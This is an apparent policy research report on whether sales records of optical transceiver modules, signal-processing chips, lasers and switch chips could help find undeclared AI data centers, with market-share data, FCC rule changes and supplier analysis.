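# Monitoring optical DSPs, lasers and switch chips instead of transceiver modules to find undeclared AI data centers

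## The parts of an AI network and what makes one worth monitoring

Optical networking equipment links the racks of a data center by sending light through glass fiber. AI clusters need a lot of it because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips (accelerators) that work together and continually exchange results. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit such training. Any such agreement would have to deal with undeclared data centers, which are sites with many AI chips that their owners have not reported as required. Because a hidden cluster also needs a network, sales of network parts could help reveal it.

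Monitoring here means collecting and checking records of who makes, sells and receives an item, not banning its sale. The obvious firms to monitor are those that assemble transceiver modules, the pluggable units that turn electrical signals into light and back at the ends of a fiber. A monitor could also look upstream, to the firms that make the chips and lasers inside the modules or the chips inside network switches. This is attractive because some of these stages may be chokepoints, with few suppliers and no easy substitute.

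### What verification researchers make of supplier records

Paperwork is worth checking because buildings can be hard to identify as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to become intractable as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellite imagery works well above about 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia accelerator that researchers use as a unit of computing power), because a building of that size needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One image classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These findings apply only when owners are not hiding their sites. If owners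 do hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellite imagery combined with supply-chain measures is probably powerful while a submerged site is under construction, but that detection becomes much harder once the site is complete. Network equipment is also worth monitoring because it arrives during construction and its invoices remain afterward.

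The idea of asking suppliers appears in the literature but gets little weight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats the search for undeclared clusters as one of the basic tasks of verification. Its main methods for this include whistleblower programs, interviews, national intelligence, and a chain of custody for AI chips, which is an unbroken record of who held each chip from factory to final site. Inspectors would test this record on random samples. Information from data center suppliers is one of 15 further mechanisms described as "merely supplemental". The paper covers it in two sentences, which state that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, and that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips.

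A mechanism is on that list if it cannot complete any verification task alone, or if a violator could clearly evade it even when states implement it well. Baker and colleagues do not specify which of these reasons applies to supplier information. They explain that weak mechanisms are still worth having because the effort to evade one may expose a violator to a stronger one. For example, a violator who builds underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and its staff might reveal the project. The same reasoning applies to a network part that only a few companies make.

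*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data analysis and financial intelligence among its ten methods, and classes both as methods a government can use without the suspected state's consent. Customs analysts would look for a surge in imports of high-performance GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of accelerator) "or other critical components" into a region, far beyond what the declared facilities there need. The precedent is Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks sales of American defense equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and investigators would compare the payments with customs entries.

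Wasil and colleagues also list weaknesses in these methods. A country may make the key parts itself, its builders may use older chips, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. Analysts will also find it hard to tell components for an authorized site from those for an unauthorized one. Wasil and colleagues write that an import surge "would indicate non-compliance", but given these weaknesses, it would only be a reason to ask questions. They don't estimate how often either method would succeed.

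Most detailed work on sales records concerns the accelerators themselves. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on several years of records from AI chip manufacturers and distributors. Domestic authorities would compare the full records with declared clusters, while international inspectors could spot-check samples. According to the paper, even a classified government program would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

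*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives reasons for tracking chips instead of buildings. A state could spread one training run over many clusters of 5,000 H100s, each drawing only about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. The chip supply chain, however, passes through fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Accelerators are also close to what an agreement on AI development would regulate, whereas most data centers contain none. Network parts may also have a narrow supply chain, but they are a less precise sign of AI development than accelerators because ordinary cloud data centers buy modules and switches too.

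Even if a monitor can follow accelerators, it is worth monitoring network parts too, because the accelerator records will have gaps. Some chips changed hands before any agreement existed, smugglers move others, and a state may produce its own. A cluster of untraced accelerators still needs a network, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Their table of monitoring policies from the eight proposals covers AI chips, chip plants, payments and the use of computing power, but not network parts.

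### The path of a bit

Two accelerators in the same rack can usually communicate over copper wire. At high data rates, copper distorts the signal over distance, so links between racks use fiber. Operators do not use fiber everywhere because an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-meter passive copper cable, according to a 2026 account of the transceiver supply chain in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The fiber links that matter for monitoring are in the back-end network, which connects accelerators to each other across racks and is separate from the network that serves users and storage.

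Suppose an accelerator in one rack sends a bit to an accelerator in another. The bit leaves as a voltage, normally through a network card, and reaches a switch. A single large chip inside the switch, the switch ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), reads the address on the data packet containing the bit and forwards the packet to one of the chip's ports. The number of ports on the chip is its radix. The signal then crosses the circuit board to the module at the front of the switch and degrades badly on the way.

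The module's digital signal processor, or DSP, therefore first cleans up and re-times the signal, which takes about half of the module's power budget. The module then puts the data onto a beam of light, using one of two common designs. In one, an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) both makes the light and switches it to carry data. The other uses silicon photonics, which are optical circuits on a silicon chip. A continuous-wave (CW) laser emits steady light, and a separate modulator on the silicon writes the data into it. Silicon tends to release energy as heat rather than light, so in both designs the laser is made from another semiconductor, indium phosphide (InP). A silicon-photonics module can share one laser among several data lanes and so needs fewer lasers, which anyone estimating the number of modules from laser sales would have to account for.

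At the far end of the fiber, a second module reverses the process. A photodetector turns the light into a faint current, an amplifier boosts it, and the module's own DSP recovers the data. The bit passes into another switch ASIC, or straight to a network card, and on to the second accelerator. Every module holds parts for both directions, along with a small controller and passive optics such as lenses, filters and isolators. Innolight, a Chinese company and the world's largest module vendor, puts the passive optics at 10 to 20 percent of a module's material cost. Bigger clusters have more tiers of switches, and each tier adds switch chips and modules to the path. Modules are named for their speed, so an 800G module carries 800 gigabits a second and a 1.6T module carries twice that.

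### Who sells to whom

Makers of DSPs and lasers sell to module assemblers such as Innolight or the American firm Coherent. Makers of switch ASICs sell to switch builders such as Arista, though some firms build switches around their own chips. Cloud companies and other operators buy the finished modules and switches, either directly or through distributors and equipment vendors, and send them to a site.

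Each sale record usually names only the next holder. The DSP maker's invoice names the assembler, and the assembler's invoice names a cloud company, a reseller or a warehouse. Documents include a building's address only near the end of the chain. If a company uses its own laser in its own module, or its own chip in its own switch, there may be no outside sale to record, and a monitor would need production figures instead.

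### Five tests

How useful the makers' records would be depends on five properties of the part.

The top-three share measures concentration as the combined market share of the three largest suppliers. A high share means that a monitor has few firms to watch, but not that it sees every sale. In a hypothetical market with only three suppliers, the top-three share is 100 percent. Supplier A reports its sales but sells a quarter of its output through distributors that keep no usable resale records. Supplier B reports everything and sells directly to users. Supplier C does not take part in the monitoring.

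| Supplier | Units sold | Units in reported sales | Units traced to an end buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| B | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 900,000 (90%) | 750,000 (75%) |

Even the 75 percent figure overstates how well the monitor would do, because a buyer hiding a cluster does not choose suppliers at random. If the cluster needs 50,000 units, its owner can buy half of C's output, or a third of what A sells through distributors, without appearing in any end-buyer record. The monitor's best chance of detecting the purchase is then through indirect evidence. If the units came from C, its regular customers would have to find 50,000 units elsewhere, and A and B might report unexplained new orders.

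A supplier's legal jurisdiction determines which government can compel it to hand over records. A supplier under the authority of the government that runs the hidden site is of little use for monitoring. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies dominate the top of the transceiver chain, the finished modules, but depend on Western companies in the middle, while China controls basic materials at the bottom. Jurisdiction also affects customs data. A module that a Chinese firm assembles and installs in China crosses no border, so the customs method in Wasil et al. would miss it, but a foreign DSP inside it will have crossed one.

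A part's value for monitoring also depends on whether a cluster can do without it. Copper can replace optics over short distances. Linear-drive modules leave out the DSP and rely on the switch chip to clean up the signal. Co-packaged optics put the optical parts beside the switch chip, which shortens the lossy electrical path and removes the need for pluggable modules but makes servicing much more expensive. An operator could also use slower parts of an older generation. Even an expensive or slow substitute counts, because a state or company hiding a data center may accept costs that a commercial operator would refuse. Scher and Thiergart think a 30 percent cost penalty for splitting a training run over 20 sites would be well within the budget of a state determined to violate an agreement.

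The more sales lie between a seller and the final site, the less likely the seller is to know where that site is. US rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade networks, finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. That finding concerns accelerators, which are expensive and under export control; sellers of a cheaper part inside a module have less reason to ask who the end user is. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, while its catalog of identified facilities accounted for 15 percent. The catalog covered only large sites, so the true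 gap between known owners and known locations is smaller than these figures suggest, but sales records alone do not close it.

The last property is the share of demand that comes from outside AI. Baker and colleagues make the related point that the more specialized a resource is to large-scale AI, the less a verifier has to pry into unrelated business. They rate high-end AI chips as relatively specialized, electricity as somewhat specialized in some cases, and water as not specialized at all. Network parts are not among the six resources they rate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. The estimate predates the AI construction of the past two years, and power is only a rough guide to purchases of optics. Still, a monitor who counted every module would mostly have been counting those in ordinary data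 centers. Restricting the count to the fastest modules should help if AI clusters buy a larger share of those.

### Fewer firms, more distant records

Monitoring further up the supply chain improves some of these properties but worsens others. If two or three companies design nearly all DSPs while many more assemble modules, a monitor who works with the DSP designers has fewer companies to deal with and fewer small firms to overlook. But a DSP designer's records end at the assembler, at least one sale before the chips reach the cloud company and further still from the data center site.

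A DSP designer's sales records can be used to check a module assembler's, even though they don't show where the modules were installed. If an assembler receives 200,000 DSPs, puts one in each module, and reports selling 180,000 modules, the other 20,000 chips are in stock, were scrapped, or went into modules it sold without reporting them. An auditor can investigate the difference. Whether a part is worth monitoring therefore depends on whether the wider coverage justifies the loss of location data, given that someone further down the supply chain must still disclose where the equipment went.

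## Transceiver module makers and the draft US import ban

A monitor who tracks chips and lasers instead of transceiver modules bypasses the firms that assemble the modules, so those firms' records are the baseline for judging the records of chip and laser makers. Market figures for 2026 don't show that there are too many assemblers to watch. The more serious problem with watching them is that the largest are Chinese.

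### How concentrated the market is

Cignal AI, a research firm that follows the optical equipment market, estimates that optical components for data centers brought in $7.7 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Two Chinese makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, ranked first and second, with $2.6 billion (34 percent) and $1.1 billion (14 percent). Together with HG Genuine, another Chinese maker, they had 51 percent. This leaves HG Genuine with only about 3 percent, so another supplier may have ranked third. The third-largest supplier cannot have sold more than Eoptolink, so the top three had between 51 and about 62 percent.

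Other published figures differ, partly because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) covers finished transceivers and ranks Coherent second, ahead of Eoptolink. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives China a 56 percent share, apparently of manufacturing capacity rather than sales.

| Who | Share of what | Period | Share | Source |
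|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | Data center optical component revenue | First quarter of 2025 | 25% | Cignal AI |
| Innolight | Data center optical component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | 34% | Cignal AI |
| Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine | Data center optical component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | 51% | Cignal AI |
| Innolight | Transceiver revenue | 2025 | About 27% | Counterpoint Research |
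| Coherent | Transceiver revenue | 2025 | About 17% | Counterpoint Research |
| All Chinese makers | Data center optical component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | About 60% | Cignal AI |
| All Chinese makers | Transceiver revenue | August 2026 estimate | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| All Chinese makers | Transceiver units | August 2026 estimate | Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research |
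| All Chinese makers | Manufacturing capacity | August 2026 estimate | 56% | Martindale |

The two figures for Innolight differ mostly because they cover different periods. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at more than $5 billion, or about 26 percent of the market, close to Counterpoint's 27 percent. Innolight then gained share while the whole market doubled.

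Cignal AI ranks Coherent third for the same year. Its *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) sorts component sales into data centers, telecom, industry and consumer goods. A company that sells into several of these markets can gain or lose share depending on how the analyst divides sales among them, which may be another cause of the disagreement about Coherent.

Chinese makers have a larger share of units than of revenue because their modules sell for less on average. If they ship two-thirds of the units and earn 60 percent of the revenue, their average module sells for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. They may charge less for the same product or sell more of the slower types. The unit share matters more for monitoring because a cluster needs a certain number of modules regardless of price.

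On any of these measures, a monitor working with five or six firms would cover most of the market, but the rest would still be large enough to supply a hidden site. Shortages have also pushed cloud builders from the usual two or three suppliers to between five and seven, according to LightCounting, another market research firm, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026). A monitor checking a single buyer would therefore have to combine the records of up to seven makers.

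So many modules are sold that monitors would need individual trade records to find an undeclared cluster. Cignal AI counted more than 42 million modules of 400G or faster shipped in 2025, and its *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) puts shipments in the first quarter of 2026 145 percent above those of a year earlier. A cluster that needed 50,000 modules would account for about 0.1 percent of the 2025 total, too little to detect from changes in aggregate sales.

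An auditor could easily miss an order for 50,000 modules at Innolight but would probably notice it at Applied Optoelectronics, a small American supplier. Dividing 2025 revenue by the number of fast modules gives an average price of at most about $450, because the revenue also includes slower products. At that price, the order would cost about $22 million, which is less than 1 percent of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 but more than a quarter of Applied Optoelectronics' $81 million. An AI cluster would need faster and more expensive modules than the average, so the real cost would be higher, but the order would still be a much larger share of revenue at Applied Optoelectronics.

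Module makers are also fairly hard to replace. Cignal AI thinks module production would be harder to scale up than laser production, because the industry lacks assembly lines, test equipment and customer-approved capacity. It expects Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the output of the three Chinese firms. Counterpoint Research similarly doubts that Coherent and Lumentum, another American supplier, could absorb the volume of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. But both judgments are about replacing half the world's supply. A hidden cluster needs only a tiny part of that, which a smaller assembler could provide.

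### What a module maker knows about its customers

Unlike its suppliers, a module maker knows who buys the finished product. Its order book shows the model, quantity and delivery dates for each customer. Cignal AI, an outside observer, estimates that more than 60 percent of Innolight's business comes from American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Innolight's records would break this down by customer and by month.

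Module makers often learn about a customer's plans before they deliver any modules, because a cloud company has to test and approve each supplier's modules before placing large orders. Some suppliers also help design new types. Innolight has said publicly that it is taking part in a Google project for a 2.4-terabit module. A monitor could use such contacts to learn which buyers are preparing to build large networks, although a buyer who wanted to stay hidden could order a standard model that others had already tested.

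A module maker may not know who uses its modules when another company sells them. If a company such as Cisco relabels and sells a module that Innolight made, Innolight's records show only the sale to Cisco. Contract manufacturing has a similar effect. Nvidia is among the leading vendors of 800G modules and relies heavily on Fabrinet to make its optical products, so Fabrinet may know only that Nvidia ordered them. In both cases, the company whose name is on the module has the customer list.

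The third is bulk buying by companies with many sites. Microsoft is building 35 data centers around the United States and plans 134 more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. An invoice to a company that size does not identify the building. If such a company wanted to hide one more site, it could include that site's modules in its ordinary orders, and only its internal delivery records would show where they went.

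### Chinese makers and Chinese buyers

Because Chinese companies make most modules, the Chinese government has the most power to compel or forbid disclosure of sales. That power matters less for data centers outside China than the market shares suggest, because a monitor may be able to get the records from buyers instead. When Innolight sells to an American cloud company, both firms record the sale, and US authorities can demand the buyer's copy. Counterpoint Research estimates that the leading Chinese makers earn more than 90 percent of their 800G and 1.6T revenue from overseas buyers, mostly American hyperscalers.

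A hidden site in China would be much harder to find this way, because the seller and buyer could both be Chinese, leaving no record of the sale outside the country. Innolight and other Chinese makers have added factories in Thailand and Indonesia, where foreign governments could inspect the plants and check exports. But these factories mainly serve customers outside China, so a Chinese project would have no reason to buy from them.

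Counterpoint reports that US export controls on AI processors limit Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to less dense clusters, which need only 100G and 400G modules. If the same is true of a secret Chinese project, a monitor who ignored modules below 800G to exclude ordinary data centers would also miss that project.

### The July rule on component parts

In 2026, American officials have also worried about Chinese control of this layer, for reasons unrelated to hidden clusters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that emit radio-frequency energy, including fast digital electronics that emit it only as a side effect. A 2021 law bars the agency from authorizing new equipment on its Covered List, which names products that other US authorities have judged an unacceptable security risk. The FCC maintains the list but cannot add to it on its own initiative.

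Until December 2025, the FCC's list covered only products from particular companies, such as Huawei. The FCC then began to list whole categories of foreign-made equipment, starting with drones, then routers in March 2026. On July 28 it added power inverters and advanced robots, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

Six days before that last addition, the FCC adopted a rule on parts. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars new devices that contain a "logic-bearing hardware component" made by a company on the list, if the list would bar that company's own version of the device. For example, the FCC already refused to authorize telecommunications equipment from Huawei, and it will now also refuse another firm's telecommunications equipment that contains a Huawei chip.

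The definition covers any physical part that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. It excludes housings, connectors and simple resistors. A transceiver module qualifies because it contains a DSP and a small controller, and a DSP would qualify by itself. A bare laser chip apparently would not, because it has no digital logic, so even a strict version of this rule would give a monitor no information about lasers.

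The rule is broad but does not restrict the main module makers. According to ChinaTalk, none of the largest Chinese transceiver vendors is on the Covered List. The FCC considered covering parts from any company under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary but decided against it for the time being, citing thin evidence in its record and practical difficulties that manufacturers had described. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on September 11, took effect on October 13, and applies only to new authorizations.

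### The draft ban on new Chinese models

On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers. According to ChinaTalk's account of the report, officials feared Chinese firms could steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Anonymous sources told Reuters that officials wanted the ban in force by the end of the year but might still change or shelve it. By the end of that week, Innolight's share price had fallen 10 percent and Coherent's had risen 17 percent.

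Industry analysts doubt the spying argument. Cignal AI notes that a transceiver cannot store or analyze traffic and has no management connection of its own, and that many hyperscalers encrypt data before it reaches the module. ChinaTalk considers disruption of service the only plausible threat, and found no public example of a sabotaged transceiver.

The first reports did not specify what "new" and "Chinese" would mean. Cignal AI expects that cheaper revisions of existing 800G and 1.6T modules would count as new, which would greatly widen the ban. It also asks how the FCC would classify a module that Innolight assembles in Malaysia with an American DSP and American lasers and sells under TeraHop, its brand outside China. Companies could easily avoid a rule based on the country of manufacture by moving assembly, but a rule that names them would apply wherever they build.

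Cignal AI reads the Reuters report as pointing toward a ban on named companies. ChinaTalk describes a different precedent, in which "foreign-produced" means anything made outside the United States or without mostly American content, as it does for drones and the other categories. A transceiver rule on that model would not need to mention China, and it would also cover modules from allied countries unless their makers obtained an exemption.

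Buyers objected to both versions. On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include cloud and optics companies, asked the FCC not to list transceivers or any foreign company that makes them. Cignal AI warned that China might retaliate by restricting materials for indium phosphide lasers. It also expected higher prices and a slower data center buildout, and doubted that the measure would last.

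In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Microsoft had met with the White House science office and the National Security Council to argue against the ban. John Miller of ITI said that AI chips could sit unused without transceivers. The administration had floated a compromise that would ban only Chinese modules that run at 3.2 terabits a second. Production of these modules is not due to expand until 2028, and installation is due to start in 2029, so American makers would have time to add capacity. Chinese 800G and 1.6T modules, which today's clusters use, would remain legal.

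The compromise was still under consideration at that point. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), which the law firm published on November 25, lists drones, routers, inverters and robots among the covered product categories, but not transceivers.

A ban would do little to help a monitor even if it took full effect. It would move some American purchases to suppliers that US authorities can question, but the authorities can already question the American buyers. It would not affect Chinese makers' sales in China. The FCC authorizes models, not units, so its files identify a device's maker but not its buyers. Uncertainty about the start date might encourage buyers to stock up, which would make sales records harder to interpret.

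### What the FCC's files show about tracing origin

The FCC's experience with other products is more useful to a monitor than the ban itself, because it shows how easily a seller can misstate where a product came from. In July 2026, the agency moved against Odyssey Robot, a drone company that had allegedly claimed to build its drones in the United States. The company had named an American assembler in its application, which the rules did not require, and the assembler denied building the drones. The FCC said it learned of the alleged false statement only through that detail.

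Relabeling has caused similar trouble. In 2024, after researchers disclosed security flaws in Eken's doorbell cameras, a new applicant named Converge Beauty obtained separate FCC identification numbers for electrically identical cameras. Eken employees had signed the paperwork. When a second company applies under its own name, nothing in the FCC's files connects the two products, so the agency cannot quickly find the other brands if one proves dangerous. A monitor who relied on transceiver brand names would have the same difficulty.

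To address this, the FCC has proposed that applicants submit a signed bill of materials listing every part of a device, who made it and where, and the share of the parts' value that comes from each location. Manufacturers would have to report changes within 30 days. A narrower option would cover only critical parts, and the FCC's examples include semiconductors and optical transceivers. The agency estimates a cost of up to $10,000 per product for hardware, and thinks that about half of the equipment it reviews already meets the proposed requirements. The comment period closed in September, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026).

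Such a list would give a monitor the number of DSPs and lasers in each module type, which an auditor needs to check chip deliveries against module sales. A second company's records also matter, as the Odyssey case shows. The FCC caught the alleged false claim only when another company contradicted it.

The FCC's exemption process suggests one way to obtain records from foreign companies. Makers of listed products can apply for conditional approval if they disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe reports that 71 companies had received approval by late November, and that the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24. Companies evidently will disclose a good deal to keep selling in the United States. Innolight gets most of its business there, so it might accept similar terms, but an outright ban would remove its reason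 to do so.

Even then, Beijing could forbid Innolight to report its sales inside China, and a monitor would need that data to find a Chinese site. But according to Counterpoint, Innolight and Eoptolink buy their high-speed DSPs from two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, whose records are subject to US law.

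## Signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell

How much Broadcom's and Marvell's records could replace Innolight's own depends partly on whether a module can work without a DSP.

### How the chip repairs a signal

A module splits its traffic among parallel channels called lanes. An 800G module typically has eight 100G lanes, and newer designs use 200G lanes. The switch sends a rapid series of voltage levels, called symbols, on each lane. Older links used two levels, so each symbol carried one bit. Current links use PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation), so each symbol carries two bits. This doubles the data rate at the same number of symbols per second. But within the same voltage range, the gap between neighboring levels is a third as large, so it takes much less noise to turn one level into another.

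According to *Marvell's DSP Dilemma* (Patel, 2023), the DSP first measures the voltage of this signal and converts it to numbers, then equalizes the signal, undoing the smearing that the circuit board causes. Suppose the four levels are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and 40 percent of each symbol's voltage spills into the next one. If the switch sends 3 and then 1, the second symbol arrives as 2.2, and a receiver that picks the nearest level reads it as 3. An equalizer that has learned the size of the spill subtracts 1.2 and gets 1 again. With only two levels, −3 and 3, a −3 that follows a 3 arrives as −1.8, which is still well below zero, so the receiver reads it correctly without equalization.

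The DSP also re-times the data. The switch sends no separate clock signal, so the DSP works out from the data when each symbol starts and ends. It samples each symbol near the middle and sends the data on with a clean clock. Otherwise the timing errors from the circuit board would add to those from the optics.

To correct the errors that remain, the sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver find and repair a limited number of wrong ones. These extra bits are the main reason a 200G lane runs at about 212 gigabits a second. The switch or network card usually does most of the error correction, and some DSPs add a lighter error-correcting code.

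The DSP finally turns the numbers back into a voltage and sends it to the driver, a chip that powers the laser or modulator. The DSP in the receiving module then repeats the process.

Faster lanes tolerate less distortion. A symbol on a 200G lane lasts about 9.4 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), half as long as on a 100G lane, so the same smearing reaches further into the symbols that follow. On the 400G lanes now in development, a symbol lasts less than 5 picoseconds. Faster lanes also use higher frequencies, which circuit boards weaken more.

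### Current products

Marvell entered this market in 2021 by buying Inphi, then the leading designer of PAM4 DSPs. Marvell describes its 5-nanometer Nova chip, from 2023, as the first 1.6T DSP with 200G lanes. Ara followed in 2024 and uses a 3-nanometer process that reduces its power draw. Marvell says it now ships Ara "in mass volume".

Broadcom's competing line for 200G lanes is Sian. LightCounting (2024) described Sian2 as a 1.6T chip with eight electrical and eight optical lanes, and Broadcom followed it in 2025 with Sian3, a 3-nanometer version. In March 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced Taurus, another 3-nanometer chip, which feeds eight electrical lanes into four optical lanes of 400G each. Broadcom had only begun to send samples to early customers, and Liu (2026) puts volume production a year later, so few clusters built in 2026 could contain Taurus.

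An auditor can tell from a DSP's part number roughly what kind of module it is for, but the number of chips per module can vary. Broadcom says its Taurus DSP suits modules from 1.6T to 3.2T. Each chip handles 1.6T, so a 3.2T module would presumably need two.

Neither company manufactures its own DSPs. LightCounting reported in 2024 that MaxLinear, a smaller American designer, had chosen Samsung's foundry for its 1.6T chip, Rushmore, while its competitors used TSMC. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also makes most of the world's AI accelerators.

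### Chips for longer distances

The links discussed so far are inside a data center. Links between cities use a different chip, the coherent DSP (unrelated to the module maker Coherent). A PAM4 receiver measures only the light's brightness, while a coherent receiver also measures its phase and polarization by mixing the incoming light with light from its own laser. This allows more bits per symbol and lets the DSP correct distortion that builds up over hundreds of kilometers. Marvell's newest coherent module runs at 1.6T and, according to Marvell, can connect data centers up to 1,000 kilometers apart.

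The two markets have different suppliers and very different sizes. Cignal AI found that Marvell and Acacia, a Cisco subsidiary, dominated coherent DSPs for 400G pluggable modules. At 800G, it expects stronger competition from Ciena and Nokia, and forecasts just over 200,000 of these long-distance ports in 2026. Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* reports that 1.6T modules for use inside data centers should pass 10 million units in the same year.

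A monitor should count the two types separately. Coherent DSPs would be little help in finding a cluster in a single building, but they could help expose a training run split among distant sites. Far fewer of them are sold, so an auditor could check each large order, though many of those orders would come from telephone companies.

"Coherent-lite" chips use a simplified version of coherent transmission for distances that Counterpoint Research puts at 2 to 20 kilometers. Cignal AI names Ciena, Marvell and Qualcomm as designers. It describes deployments at 800G and 1.6T as failures, but sees a possible role inside data centers at 3.2T and beyond. If data centers adopt these chips, a count limited to PAM4 chips would miss some back-end networks.

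### Marvell's market share

Analysts agree that Marvell leads in PAM4 DSPs, though reliable numbers are much harder to find. Patel described it as dominant in 2023, and Liu (2026) still did in November 2026, in *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*.

The most widely cited figure for Marvell's market share is 60 to 80 percent. Rallies' *Marvell Captures 60–80% of 800G Optical Module Market with Celestial AI Boost* presents it as a share of 800G modules, which cannot be right, because Innolight and Eoptolink lead that market. *Marvell Targets AI Interconnect Market with 60–80% 800G Module Dominance*, from the same investor site, presents it as a share of the DSPs in those modules. This is more plausible, but the range deserves little trust because the site uses it for two different markets. BEP Research's *The Quiet Architect*, an investor newsletter, puts Marvell's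 share at roughly 70 percent.

Commercial market reports don't settle the matter either. LP Information's *Global PAM4 DSP Market Growth 2025-2031* names Marvell, Broadcom, MaxLinear, MACOM and NOEIC as the main suppliers, but its public abstract leaves the combined share of the top two blank. Global Info Research's *Global Optical Module DSP Chips Market 2026* estimates that the industry made 12.6 million DSPs for optical modules in 2025, worth about $2.6 billion. Cignal AI counted more than 42 million modules of 400G or faster that year, nearly all of which would have needed at least one DSP. The 12.6 million figure may cover mainly coherent chips, but it looks far too high for those alone.

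Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) also casts doubt on that estimate. It reports more than $6 billion in data center revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, roughly half of it from optical interconnect. That half is about $3 billion, more than Global Info Research's figure for the whole market. The comparison is rough because Marvell also sells drivers, amplifiers and complete long-distance modules.

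Marvell's share cannot be determined from the same revenue. If its chips went into 60 to 80 percent of the 42 million modules, it earned at most $90 to $120 per module. If they went into 40 percent, it earned at most about $180. Both are possible because the average module sold for up to $450.

LightCounting and Cignal AI both sell reports on DSPs, but a search found no public PAM4 market share figures from either firm. The available evidence supports ranking Marvell first and Broadcom second, but not a figure for the combined share of the top three suppliers. Counterpoint's finding that Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fast DSPs from Marvell and Broadcom is better evidence of concentration than any of the percentages.

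### Two changes that could affect the records

In November 2026 Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, the American laser maker, for $115 billion. Lumentum owns a module assembler, Cloud Light, so the merged company would compete with the firms that buy Marvell's DSPs. The market research firm TrendForce notes that Chinese makers of 800G and 1.6T modules rely heavily on Marvell's chips (Semiconductor Today, *Marvell’s acquisition of Lumentum could challenge Broadcom’s market leadership, says TrendForce*). They could suffer if the merged company favored its own subsidiary or sold DSPs only with lasers.

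After the merger, some DSPs would move from one division to another without an outside sale that a monitor could track. The merger would also give module makers a reason to find another supplier before the deal closes, though they may not switch quickly. Burke (2026), in *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*, explains that testing a new module takes a long time and that assemblers are reluctant to redesign one around a different DSP. China must also approve the merger, and Beijing could use its review to set conditions on how Marvell treats its Chinese customers.

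The other change is that Nvidia may supply some of its own DSPs. Burke cites reports that it is developing 1.6T DSPs to meet about half of its internal demand. Nvidia is already a leading vendor of 800G modules, so millions of chips could no longer appear in Broadcom's and Marvell's sales records. US authorities could still question Nvidia, but they would need its production figures.

### Smaller and Chinese suppliers

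Several other companies sell or plan to sell PAM4 DSPs, but there is little public evidence of how many they ship. According to LightCounting, MaxLinear announced its 1.6T chip in 2024 without product details. IEEE ComSoc reports that MaxLinear's growth accelerated in the second quarter of 2026, but the company also sells other kinds of chips. Credo, another American company, announced a transmit-only DSP for 800G modules in 2023. *MediaTek's Airoha takes on US giants in optical comms DSP chip arena* (Liu) describes the entry of Airoha, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek.

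The most important question is whether China can make its own DSPs. LP Information's list includes NOEIC, a state-backed optoelectronics center in Wuhan, but the abstract gives no product speeds or shipments. Cignal AI counts Huawei among the equipment makers that have long designed their own coherent DSPs. These are harder to design than PAM4 chips, so China has engineers with relevant experience.

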